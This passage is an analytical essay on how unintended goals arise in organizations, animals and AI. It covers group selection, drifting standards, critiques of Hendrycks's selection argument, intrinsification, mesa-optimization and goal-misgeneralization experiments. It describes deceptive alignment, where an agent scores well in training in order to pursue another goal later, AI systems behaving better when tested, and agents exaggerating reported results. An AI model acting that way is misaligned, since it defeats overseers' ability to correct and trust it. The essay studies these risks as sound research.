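Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is the trait, such as height, and Δz̄ is the change in its average. Relative fitness, ω, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov(ω, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The last term is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted by number of offspring. A population grows taller if tall people have more children, or if children tend to be taller than their parents.

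The Price equation is not specific to biology, so people can also apply it to songs or car designs. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it to both natural selection and learning by algorithms. But the equation holds for any population whose members we can match with their successors, so the fact that it fits a process does not show that the process is dangerous, or even that it resembles evolution in the wild.

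When individuals belong to groups, one can divide the change into a part that arises between the groups and a part that arises within them. For groups of equal size, the equation becomes:

Δz̄ = Cov(Ω, Z) + E(Ω ΔZ)

Z is now the trait's average value in a group, and ΔZ is the change in that average. Ω is the group's average fitness relative to the whole population. The covariance measures whether groups with more of the trait grow faster, and the other term measures how the trait spreads within groups.

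Suppose that organizations A and B have ten units each. Two of A's units and eight of B's serve themselves, and the rest serve the mission. A mission-serving unit leaves two successors in A, where most of its neighbors cooperate, but only one in B. A self-serving unit leaves three successors in A and two in B. Every successor behaves like its parent.

| | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-serving share at first | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.50 |
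| Successors of mission-serving units | 8 × 2 = 16 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 18 |
| Successors of self-serving units | 2 × 3 = 6 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 22 |
| Self-serving share afterwards | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

A grows faster than B, with an average of 2.2 successors per unit against 1.8. Because A has few self-serving units, its faster growth alone would lower the overall self-serving share by 0.03. But the share rises inside both organizations, which adds 0.08, so the overall share goes up by 0.05. Competition between the organizations favors the mission, but too weakly to offset the rise inside them.

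The result changes if cooperation produces more successors. Suppose that in A a mission-serving unit leaves three successors and a self-serving one leaves four, while B stays as it was. The difference in growth between the organizations now lowers the overall self-serving share by 0.084, and the changes inside them raise it by only 0.064, so it falls to 0.48. This happens even though a self-serving unit still leaves one more successor than a mission-serving unit in the same organization. With these numbers, the overall share falls only if a mission-serving unit in A leaves at least 1.67 more successors than one in B.

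Whether the self-serving share rises or falls therefore depends on how much a unit gains by serving itself, how much this harms its organization, and how the units are distributed between organizations. If each organization had five units of each kind, neither would have an advantage, and the self-serving share could only rise. If all the mission-serving units were in A and all the self-serving ones in B, the share inside each organization could not change, and the overall share would depend on which organization grew faster.

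Even in the favorable case, if the same rates continue, the self-serving share falls to 0.46 in the second round, then rises past one half by the fifth. By then, more than half of A's own units serve themselves. Competition between organizations can protect a mission for long only if something keeps restoring the differences between them, such as new organizations founded only by mission-serving units.

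According to the textbook, this kind of group selection can spread cooperation in a model with many groups if the benefit of cooperation divided by its cost is greater than 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups. With 100 groups of up to ten members, the benefit has to be more than 1.1 times the cost, but with 100 groups of up to 1,000 it has to be more than 11 times. Cooperation therefore spreads more easily in many small groups than in a few large ones. The textbook also notes that most proposed examples of group selection in nature are highly contested.

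Conflicts between genes and organisms work the same way. For example, a mitochondrial gene that favors females can spread by leading to more daughters. But if it becomes too common, there are too few males, and the organisms that carry it have trouble passing on the rest of their genes. Selection inside the organism then favors the gene while selection between organisms acts against it.

In some bacteria that live in chains, about one cell in ten kills itself, which provides nitrogen for the others. The cells are clones with almost no genetic variation, so a dying cell helps copies of its own genes. A selfish cell could prosper at the others' expense, but selection inside the chain can't favor selfishness as long as all the cells carry the same genes.

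An organization can stop selection among its units by removing any one of the three conditions. It could remove variation by training all its units to work alike, or remove inheritance by closing each unit after its project and building the next from the original plan. It could also keep both but change which units succeed. If the head office still puts the mission first and can tell which units serve themselves, it can cut those units' budgets. They will then leave fewer successors, and selection will favor units that serve the mission.

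### Falling standards

In *Thinking in Systems* (2008), the environmental scientist Donella Meadows described another way for a system to decline, which she called drift to low performance. People judge their results by a standard that they set partly from past results, and they tend to notice bad results more than good ones. When they fall short, they lower the standard a little. Then they try less hard, because the lower standard is easier to meet.

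Suppose an organization starts with a standard of 100 and always reaches 90 percent of its current standard. Each year it moves the standard halfway towards its actual performance. In the first year it reaches 90 and lowers the standard to 95. In the second it reaches 85.5 and lowers the standard to 90.25. The standard falls 5 percent a year, so after ten years it is about 60. Every year the organization can truthfully report that it reached 90 percent of its standard. If the standard had stayed at 100, performance would have stayed at 90.

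The decline continues only if performance and the standard each affect the other. If the staff did the same work whatever the standard was, performance would stay at 90 and the standard would settle there too. The shortfalls also have to go without being offset by better years. If the organization alternated between 90 and 110 percent of its standard, the standard would lose only about 1 percent in ten years. Meadows recommended keeping the standard fixed or, better, raising it when the best results improve. But a fixed standard can be a mistake if nobody could ever have met it, or if circumstances have made it pointless.

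*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* blames slipping standards for the December 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where a toxic gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million. One explanation is that workers let water into the wrong pipes. Hendrycks instead stresses that management had failed to maintain the safety systems and train the staff, so some accident was bound to happen. This fits Meadows's trap, but a company that simply cut spending would leave much the same record. To tell which happened, we would need to know whether managers had judged the plant's safety by its own recent past.

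A similar decline can begin with good results. In Hendrycks's fictional story about future companies, people at first check their AI systems' work carefully. After months or years without a correction, the companies drop the checks to save money. Supervision declines because nothing has gone wrong, or at least nobody has noticed a problem. Keeping the target for the AI's output fixed would not help, because the companies no longer check whether the output meets it.

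Falling standards reduce how much of its goal an organization achieves, but they do not replace the goal. A hospital that accepts longer and longer waiting times is still trying to treat patients. It has displaced its goal only if it has shifted effort from treating patients to something else, such as balancing its budget.

### Do AI systems meet the conditions for selection?

Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and countries will weaken their efforts to choose safe designs. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that the result could be catastrophic.

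He thinks Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. AI systems vary because there are many of them and people adapt them to different uses. Developers copy code, imitate successful models and reuse data and training environments, so new systems resemble old ones even when they are trained from scratch. Some systems also spread more widely than others. A system might spread because it is more accurate or safer, because it only appears safer, or because people find it hard to switch off.

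He imagines, for example, that some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. An agent with the weaker rule has more options. It may seldom break the law, but it will do better when breaking it helps, so its owner will gain on competitors and others will copy the design. This can happen without anyone wanting AI systems that break the law in general.

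The example assumes that the weaker rule is profitable on balance. It might not be if customers and courts could trace violations to the agents and made their owners pay heavily for them. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments for an extreme conclusion, although biology and economics are full of suitable models. The two organizations above support his complaint, because a self-serving unit had the same advantage over its neighbors in both, yet such units became more common in one and less common in the other. We can't tell which organization AI more closely resembles without some idea of the corresponding numbers for AI.

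Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly, for any behavior that helps a system's information spread at the expense of others, with or without intent. He counts an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless as often selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, counts an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. By this definition, a mechanical loom that replaced workers was selfish too. Yet Hendrycks's introduction describes selfish agents as ones that "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans," which is a much stronger claim about their motives. Selection for useful machines could produce a lot of selfishness in the broad sense without producing any agents that lack motivation to cooperate.

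The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a related objection in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but call those conditions minimal. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents and change in small steps. But AI companies borrow ideas from one another and sometimes replace a design completely. Above all, engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and they choose which systems to build and release.

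Boudry and Friederich compare this with dog breeding. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions. But selection has made many breeds meek and obedient, because people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix, because it hardly affects whether the conditions hold. Boudry and Friederich agree about the conditions, but say the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. They are right, and this is the most serious gap in Hendrycks's argument.

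Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeders are also limited to selecting for traits they can observe. Hendrycks points out that societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without getting rid of them, partly because people inclined to them hold back when they might get caught. An AI system that recognized when it was being tested could also behave well until its release.

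Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI system would need selfish aims already in order to hide them, so deception cannot explain where those aims came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates schemers from nothing, but it is less convincing against a simpler possibility. Some systems may happen to behave worse when no one is testing them. Developers who go by test results will keep these systems along with the others, and if the untested behavior also attracts customers, they will spread without any system having planned it. For Boudry and Friederich, selfishness would still have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

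Competition between companies complicates the comparison with dogs, because no single breeder is in charge. Each developer may choose its own models carefully while the market as a whole rewards something that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich consider this possibility by looking at nuclear power and aviation, two other risky technologies, and conclude that ruthless market competition need not have the effects of blind selection. The outcome depends largely on whether buyers can see the danger and whether they are the ones who suffer from it. Airline passengers have good reason to avoid unsafe planes, but the buyer of an AI agent that quietly breaks the law may benefit while someone else is harmed.

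The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, and differ mainly about how likely people are to keep control of which AI systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems would become very dangerous if they copied themselves and competed for resources without human supervision, which they call going feral. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes Darwinian selection as a proven mechanism for producing selfish creatures, in computers as well as in living things. Hendrycks suggests in his textbook that people could select against the most harmful systems and in favor of those that faithfully help them, which amounts to domestication.

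In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish between "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They warn that current trends may soon produce AI systems that can evolve. Boudry replied that they had overstated how close the danger was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no excuse for delaying affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm. This principle supports taking precautions but doesn't establish how close the danger is.

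Living things have to wait for useful mutations, whereas AI systems can pass on what they have learned and improve by design. This difference supports both sides. Steels finds the possible speed of this evolution "deeply alarming," according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute. For Boudry and Friederich, design makes the process less Darwinian, because the designer can choose the direction. Design could make AI evolution both faster and easier to steer, as long as people remain in charge of the design. If AI systems take over designing their successors, the process may still not be blind, but it would follow their aims rather than ours.

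In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh call for measurable criteria that regulators could use to tell when a deployed system has become able to evolve. They want assessors to examine both the model and the whole system around it, which makes sense because the same model can meet Lewontin's conditions in one setting and fail them in another. Suppose an agent starts ten copies of a model, gives each a piece of a task and shuts them all down afterwards. The copies differ little, and nothing carries over to the next task, so selection among them can have almost no effect. But if the agent gives the next ten copies the notes of those that reported the best results, it has added inheritance. Selection would then favor whatever leads a copy to report good results, which might be exaggeration as easily as good work.

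## How can a means become an end inside one learner?

Intrinsification happens inside a single learner, as when someone who saved money to buy a house ends up wanting the money for its own sake. Selection, by contrast, can make a goal more common without changing what any individual agent wants.

John Stuart Mill also used money as an example in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wrote that there is nothing originally more desirable about money than about "any heap of glittering pebbles." People want it for what it will buy, yet their desire to own it is often stronger than their desire to use it, and can keep growing while they lose interest in the things it could buy. Mill explained this by association. Money has helped people satisfy so many other wishes that they come to want it directly. He thought the same was true of power and fame, although these also seem to give some pleasure of their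 own.

Mill believed that people ultimately desire only happiness, so misers, who desire money for its own sake, were a problem for him. He answered that money had become part of the miser's happiness. Critics objected that Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and that money is neither. This is a good objection to his theory of value, but not to his observation that a means can become an end.

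Mill also distinguished desire from habit. People keep doing things they once had a reason to do, sometimes against their own preference. A man who keeps saving into old age may still expect to need the money, may save out of habit without caring much about it, or may want the money for its own sake. A means has become an end only in the third case, but his bank statements would look the same in all three.

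### Motives that outlive their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport drew a general principle from cases like the miser. He argued that a motive can grow out of an older one and then continue without it, as a tree lives on after its seed stops feeding it. Many psychologists of his time instead traced adult motives back to a few instincts that everyone shares. In Allport's examples, a man who went to sea to earn a living still craves the sea after becoming a wealthy banker, and a good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when careful work costs him money.

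The sailor may have liked the sea from his first voyage. If so, his job introduced him to something pleasant, and the pleasure has kept the desire alive since. The same could be true of the teenager who takes up a kind of music to fit in. A means can become an end in this way, and the change is stable because the new end brings its own reward. But this can't explain the miser, since banknotes give hardly any pleasure apart from what people can do with them.

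Allport also cited experiments on rats. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry would often perform it when they were full. Others kept taking a long path to a goal for a time after learning a short one. W. C. Olson put collodion, a sticky liquid, on rats' ears, which made them scratch and clean themselves, and applied it again four days later. A month after the first application, he could find no trace of irritation under the microscope, but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements. Allport noted that Olson did not report whether the habit was permanent.

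In each of these cases the behavior outlasted its original cause, but none shows that the rats wanted to scratch or take the long way round. William McDougall, a rival psychologist, had already raised a related objection, that if practice turned actions into motives, walking and getting dressed should be among our strongest desires. Allport accepted this and revised his principle, now holding that a skill drives us only while we are still learning it. People who are learning to drive want to drive, but once they are experienced they mostly want to get somewhere. Art and science can remain motives for life because nobody ever finishes learning them.

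This makes the theory more useful, because it implies that open-ended means, such as money or knowledge, are more likely to become ends than means we can master. It also undermines some of Allport's own evidence. The rats had already learned their paths and habits, so under the revised principle those paths and habits should have been losing their power to motivate.

### A cue that comes before a reward

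*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* attributes the appeal of money, much as Mill did, to its association with the things people enjoy buying. Psychologists call a cue that has become rewarding in this way a secondary reinforcer. For example, an animal will work for a light or a click that has regularly come just before food.

Hendrycks adds that money can activate the brain's reward system "in the same way" as pleasant tastes or smells. The brain research gives this less support than he suggests. In one of his sources, *Activation of the human brain by monetary reward*, Thut and colleagues (1997) measured blood flow in the brains of ten people performing a task in which a correct response earned either money or just the word "ok." Parts of the frontal cortex, the midbrain and the thalamus were more active when the reward was money. But the experiment did not test tastes or smells,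 and the researchers could not completely rule out that money had just made people more alert. Kringelbach and Rolls (2004) later combined many imaging studies of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, and found that complex or abstract rewards such as money tended to activate areas further forward than taste did. The brain's responses to money and food are therefore similar in some ways but not the same.

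A bigger problem is that people in such experiments can spend what they win. Rolls (2025), in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, describes the region as learning the "expected reward value" of things such as money. A brain that only predicted what money would bring should respond to it too. To test for intrinsification, researchers could pay participants in a currency the participants knew had become worthless and see whether they still worked for it.

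Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, shows exactly what a forecast of this kind does. A program predicts how much reward will follow a cue, waits to see what happens, and corrects its prediction by a fraction of the error. For a cue that comes just before the reward, the rule is:

new value = old value + step size × (reward − old value)

Suppose the cue's value starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and a reward of 1 follows the cue every time. The value rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.9375. If the reward then stops, the value falls to 0.469, then 0.234, and continues towards zero, because the program assigns the cue value only as a sign of reward.

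Most means are several steps away from what they are for. To deal with this, the method also treats the value of the next cue as if it were a reward. Suppose that a bell comes before a light and the light comes before food, and that food stops after the fourth trial. (For simplicity, a later reward counts as much as an immediate one.)

| Trial | Food | Value of the bell | Value of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
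| 1 | Yes | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | No | 0.813 | 0.469 |
| 6 | No | 0.641 | 0.234 |
| 7 | No | 0.438 | 0.117 |
| 8 | No | 0.277 | 0.059 |

On the fifth trial the bell's value rises even though there is no food, because the light that follows it still has a high value. Someone who stopped watching there might conclude that the bell had become an end in itself, but three trials later its value has fallen by about two thirds. A means that is many steps from its reward can look independent of that reward for quite a while.

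The step size also affects how quickly a learned value falls once rewards stop. If a program gives every past trial equal weight, then after 1,000 trials with a reward, it needs another 1,000 without one before the value halves. With a step size of 0.5, the value halves after a single trial. A very slow learner could therefore pursue a useless means for years and still be acting on a forecast of reward.

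A forecast can also survive because the learner never checks it. A learner that overvalues a cue will seek it out and be disappointed. But if one bad experience gives a cue a value of −0.5 and the learner avoids it from then on, the learner will never find out that the danger has passed. Allport pointed out that a single accident or battle can leave a person with a phobia for life, and he took this as evidence of an independent motive. Avoidance could explain at least some of these cases without such a motive.

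Association therefore explains how money gains value, but not how it could keep that value if it no longer bought anything. A means has become an end only if the learner keeps pursuing it after plenty of experience that it no longer leads to the original goal.

### Spoiling the outcome

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether an action still depends on its result. They make the result unattractive and see whether the animal keeps working for it.

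Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. The researchers then taught some of the rats to dislike the food they had worked for by making them ill after they ate it. A control group learned to dislike the other food in the same way. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced food.

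The control group was necessary because an illness might make any rat press less. If pressing had still produced food, a rat could have stopped simply because a nasty taste followed each press. With the food withheld, it had to combine what it remembered about the lever with what it had since learned about the food. In two experiments, the rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group, so pressing the lever was still a means to the food. A later test confirmed that the groups' aversions were about equally strong.

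In a 1982 follow-up, Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses still pressed less if he had spoiled the food, but spoiling it made little difference to rats that had made 500. With enough practice, the rats' behavior no longer depended much on its purpose, like the behavior of Merton's rule-bound officials.

But this does not show that the rats had come to value pressing the lever. Psychologists usually interpret the result as a habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers the press without any goal. A temporal-difference learner would also keep pressing at first, because its stored value for pressing changes only when it presses and sees what follows. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to watch the rats for longer and test whether they would learn something new to reach the lever.

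| Why the rat presses | Just after the food is spoiled | After many presses without food | Would it learn a new route to the lever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It expects food it wants | Presses less | Stops | No |
| It relies on an old forecast | Keeps pressing | Stops | Only until the forecast fades |
| It has a habit | Keeps pressing | Presses less, perhaps slowly | No |
| It values pressing for itself | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing | Yes |

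For the rats with more training, Adams's experiment rules out the first explanation but not the second or third. Persistence alone is weak evidence of intrinsification, because habits and slow forecasts also produce it. It would be much stronger evidence if a rat climbed a new barrier to reach the lever long after pressing it had stopped producing food.

Even habits have proved hard to produce experimentally in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts, in which longer training did not have the effect it had on Adams's rats. Four laboratories later ran a joint preregistered study, committing to a plan before they collected data. They varied how much training people received and found no statistical evidence that the amount affected habits overall.

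Some of the earlier positive results are also in doubt. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test whose results researchers had used as evidence of habits in people. In alternative tests, participants knew enough about the outcomes of their actions for that knowledge to explain what they did, so they may have been pursuing a goal even if their behavior looked automatic.

These failures mean that the evidence for Mill's and Allport's claims about people comes mostly from everyday observation, which makes it hard to tell a habit from a desire. The failures don't show that people lack habits, because an experimenter can train someone for only a few hours or days, whereas a miser has had decades to practice.

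### Agents that keep learning and agents that do not

Hendrycks calls intrinsification in AI "feasible," but he argues only from the parallel with human learning and cites no experiment on AI. His claim that adaptability is what allows goals to drift is only partly right.

Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot by rewarding it for every parcel it delivers. A scanner opens the locked doors, so the robot learns to fetch the scanner first. Later the company removes the locks. If the robot is still learning, it can discover that it delivers more parcels without the detour, and stop fetching the scanner. But if the company froze the robot's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) when the robot left the factory, it may go on fetching the scanner for as long as it is in service.

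The frozen robot's goals have not drifted, because nothing about the robot has changed. Yet it is the one that pursues a useless means. Continued learning allows a robot to pick up new values but also to lose outdated ones, and freezing it prevents both. A frozen agent can still have a goal that it intrinsified during training, before anyone froze it. (If the scanner was useful throughout training, the mismatch that appears afterwards is a case of goal misgeneralization.)

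Continued learning doesn't guarantee a correction, either. The robot has to leave the scanner behind at least once to learn that it no longer needs it, and developers often reduce random experimentation as training goes on. Some training methods adjust the robot's actions directly, according to how much reward they lead to. These methods may not remove the detour if fetching the scanner takes no extra time, because the robot earns the same reward either way. This seems a more likely way for a former means to survive in an AI system than the one Hendrycks describes. The leftover behavior would be harmless at first but could become a problem if the robot moved to a building where the detour was dangerous.

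The analogy with people has another weakness. People enjoy many things directly, such as food, warmth and company, so a sailor who works for wages can discover that he likes the sea. A program in reinforcement learning usually receives a single number as its reward, so a means that does not contribute to that number has no other reward to keep its value up. Developers sometimes add a small bonus for useful steps, such as picking up the scanner, and this bonus could keep the robot fetching the scanner after the locks were gone. But then the developers would have rewarded the wrong thing, and the robot's goal need not have changed.

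The warehouse could also serve as an experiment. Researchers would train several robots with locked doors, then remove the locks and add a small penalty for fetching the scanner. They would stop training some robots and keep training the others, making sure they sometimes tried delivering without the scanner. If the robots that kept learning soon gave up the scanner, it was only a means. If they still fetched it after thousands of deliveries, the researchers could move it and see whether the robots found a new way to get it. A robot that did so even when this meant fewer deliveries would be a good candidate for intrinsification.

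It can be good for a means to become an end. Mill thought people should come to love virtue for its own sake, even when it does not bring the benefits that make it a virtue. He also wanted this attachment to become a habit, because feelings of pleasure and pain were too unreliable to keep people honest. Developers may want something similar from an AI agent. If an agent tells the truth only because truthful answers have earned rewards, further training that rewards a convincing lie could make it less honest. Freezing the agent before that training would preserve its honesty, but also any bad habits it had already learned.

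## How do mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization explain unintended goals?

The frozen warehouse robot kept fetching a useless scanner because of what it had learned in training. Two lines of AI research try to explain how training can produce unintended goals. Work on mesa-optimization examines what kind of algorithm a trained network runs and which objective that algorithm optimizes for. Work on goal misgeneralization examines only behavior and includes more experiments.

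### Training as a search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, start from the fact that training is a search. A network's design allows a huge number of models, one for every setting of its weights, and training moves through them towards models that score better on the base objective. In their terms, an optimizer is anything that searches internally through a set of options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training fits this definition, but a bottle cap does not, because its designer did the searching that produced a cap that keeps water in the bottle. Most networks that classify images, like the cap, do no searching of their own.

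A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. For example, it might compare several plans and carry out the one that scores best on its mesa-objective. The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent hidden inside it. Nobody chooses the mesa-objective, unlike the base objective, which programmers choose.

Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two objectives like this:

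θ\* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A network with weights θ uses the policy that does best on its mesa-objective, though a real network would only approximate that policy. Training searches for the weights whose policy does best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects the training score only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior in training get the same score.

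Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A model that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will both press the button as often as they can. Training could produce either model because both earn the same reward, even though the training data show that the reward arrives with the light and not with the press.

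### When a network benefits from searching

For many networks in 2019, it seemed better for training to do the hard work once and leave the network with a set of finely tuned rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this works less well as tasks become more varied, and they illustrate the point with a toy model. An environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It costs f(x) to produce a network that can do x bits of searching itself, and training spreads the rest evenly over the N situations. Each situation then receives

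(P − f(x)) / N + x

The network can apply all of its own search to whichever situation comes up, so that search is not divided by N. As an invented example, suppose that P is 100 and f(x) is x².

| Situations | Best amount of search | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

With two situations, search adds almost nothing, but with twenty it doubles the total.

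The model assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. But keeping the right hand on the wall is a simple rule that works in many mazes, so training on varied mazes need not produce a network that searches. Training also improves a network in small steps, and a partial search algorithm may be useless. Training might therefore never find a network that searches, even if that network would score very well, because all the networks close to it score badly. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability.

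Hubinger and colleagues list several other conditions that could make mesa-optimization more or less likely. A preference for short programs favors search, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Memory also helps, since the network can store intermediate results. A penalty on computing time makes learned search less likely, and so does building a search procedure into the system by hand, because the network then has less need to learn one. Training a network on tasks that involve predicting people might also encourage search, since people plan and the network could reuse what it learned about planning. They deliberately offered theoretical arguments instead of examples, and expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

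### Two robots that clean for the wrong reason

A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door.

Pseudo-alignment can arise because a network cannot represent the base objective exactly, which Hubinger and colleagues call approximate alignment. It can also depend on a mistaken belief, as in their example of suboptimality alignment, where a robot aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. The robot cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists.

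The kind they discuss most is proxy alignment, where the mesa-objective is a stand-in for the base objective. It has two special cases, which differ in the direction of cause and effect:

- A mesa-optimizer is side-effect aligned if pursuing its mesa-objective directly causes the base objective to increase in training. A robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible leaves the floors clean. Given the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep again.
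- A mesa-optimizer is instrumentally aligned if pursuing the base objective directly causes its mesa-objective to increase in training. A robot whose objective is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner cleans the floor because that is the easiest place to get dust. If it comes across a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil instead.

A subgoal that has taken over is closer to side-effect alignment than to instrumental alignment, despite the latter's name. Pursuing a subgoal helps achieve the larger goal, as sweeping makes floors clean. The politician who has come to value jobs for their own sake is therefore side-effect aligned with the residents' welfare, as long as more jobs make their lives better. An agency that serves the public only because good service protects its budget is instrumentally aligned, since its original purpose has become a means. Money pays for services, and good services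 bring in more money, so an organization that works for its budget may be aligned in both ways at once.

The politician, though, began with the right goal and lost it, whereas the sweeping robot may never have had any other objective. Hubinger and colleagues even suggest that training might go in the opposite direction, with a model first becoming good at pursuing proxies and only then perhaps moving closer to the base objective, because information about what the proxies are for doesn't help a model much until it can pursue them.

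"Risks from Learned Optimization" explains why training might favor a proxy. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation. A proxy can likewise reduce the computation a network needs, and it may also be simpler to represent than the base objective.

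Deceptive alignment is an extreme form of instrumental alignment. It requires a model that cares about what happens after its next update, knows that training will change it if it scores badly, and expects that threat to end. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that wants to reach corner B but is rewarded in training for reaching corner A. It goes through two rounds of training and three rounds afterwards. If it goes to A during training, it can reach B in all three later rounds. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. To an observer, the agent that waits would seem to change its goal after the second round, though it had wanted B all along.

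### The coin at the end of the level

Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal are easier to produce than agents that deceive. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the former. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

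An agent's score alone would not have shown this clearly, because it might look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with similar training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Learning to avoid monsters and lava could explain the small difference. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives stronger evidence, because making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score.

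The agent could have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies from the same training, so it is misleading to say that this agent had a single goal.

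Another of their games is a closer example of a subgoal taking over. The agent collects keys to open chests, but is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes got stuck trying to collect the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which were only a record of those it already had. Keys are a means to chests, so this looks like the case of the politician and the jobs. But the experiment does not show whether the agent ever treated keys as merely a means, so we can't call it intrinsification.

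### Longer runs and continued learning

An agent can also bring about the unfamiliar situation itself. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always around, and then let it play for 200. In the longer games, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. Its weights stayed the same throughout, although an observer might think its priorities had drifted. Its unchanged preference for shields became a bad one once the monsters were gone. Training on games of 100 steps removed the problem.

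In another of their games, the agent never stops learning. It earns a reward for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. At first it is so bad at chopping that any improvement increases its reward. Then it gets good enough to cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stays close to zero for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. This supports the idea that an agent can unlearn a bad goal if it keeps learning. But when the researchers changed the game so that a fully cleared forest never grew back, the agent still cut down every tree, and further learning could not bring them back.

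### Varying the levels

Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents did much better if just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) had a randomly placed coin. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the test. Agents in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner were harder to correct. They kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area in training.

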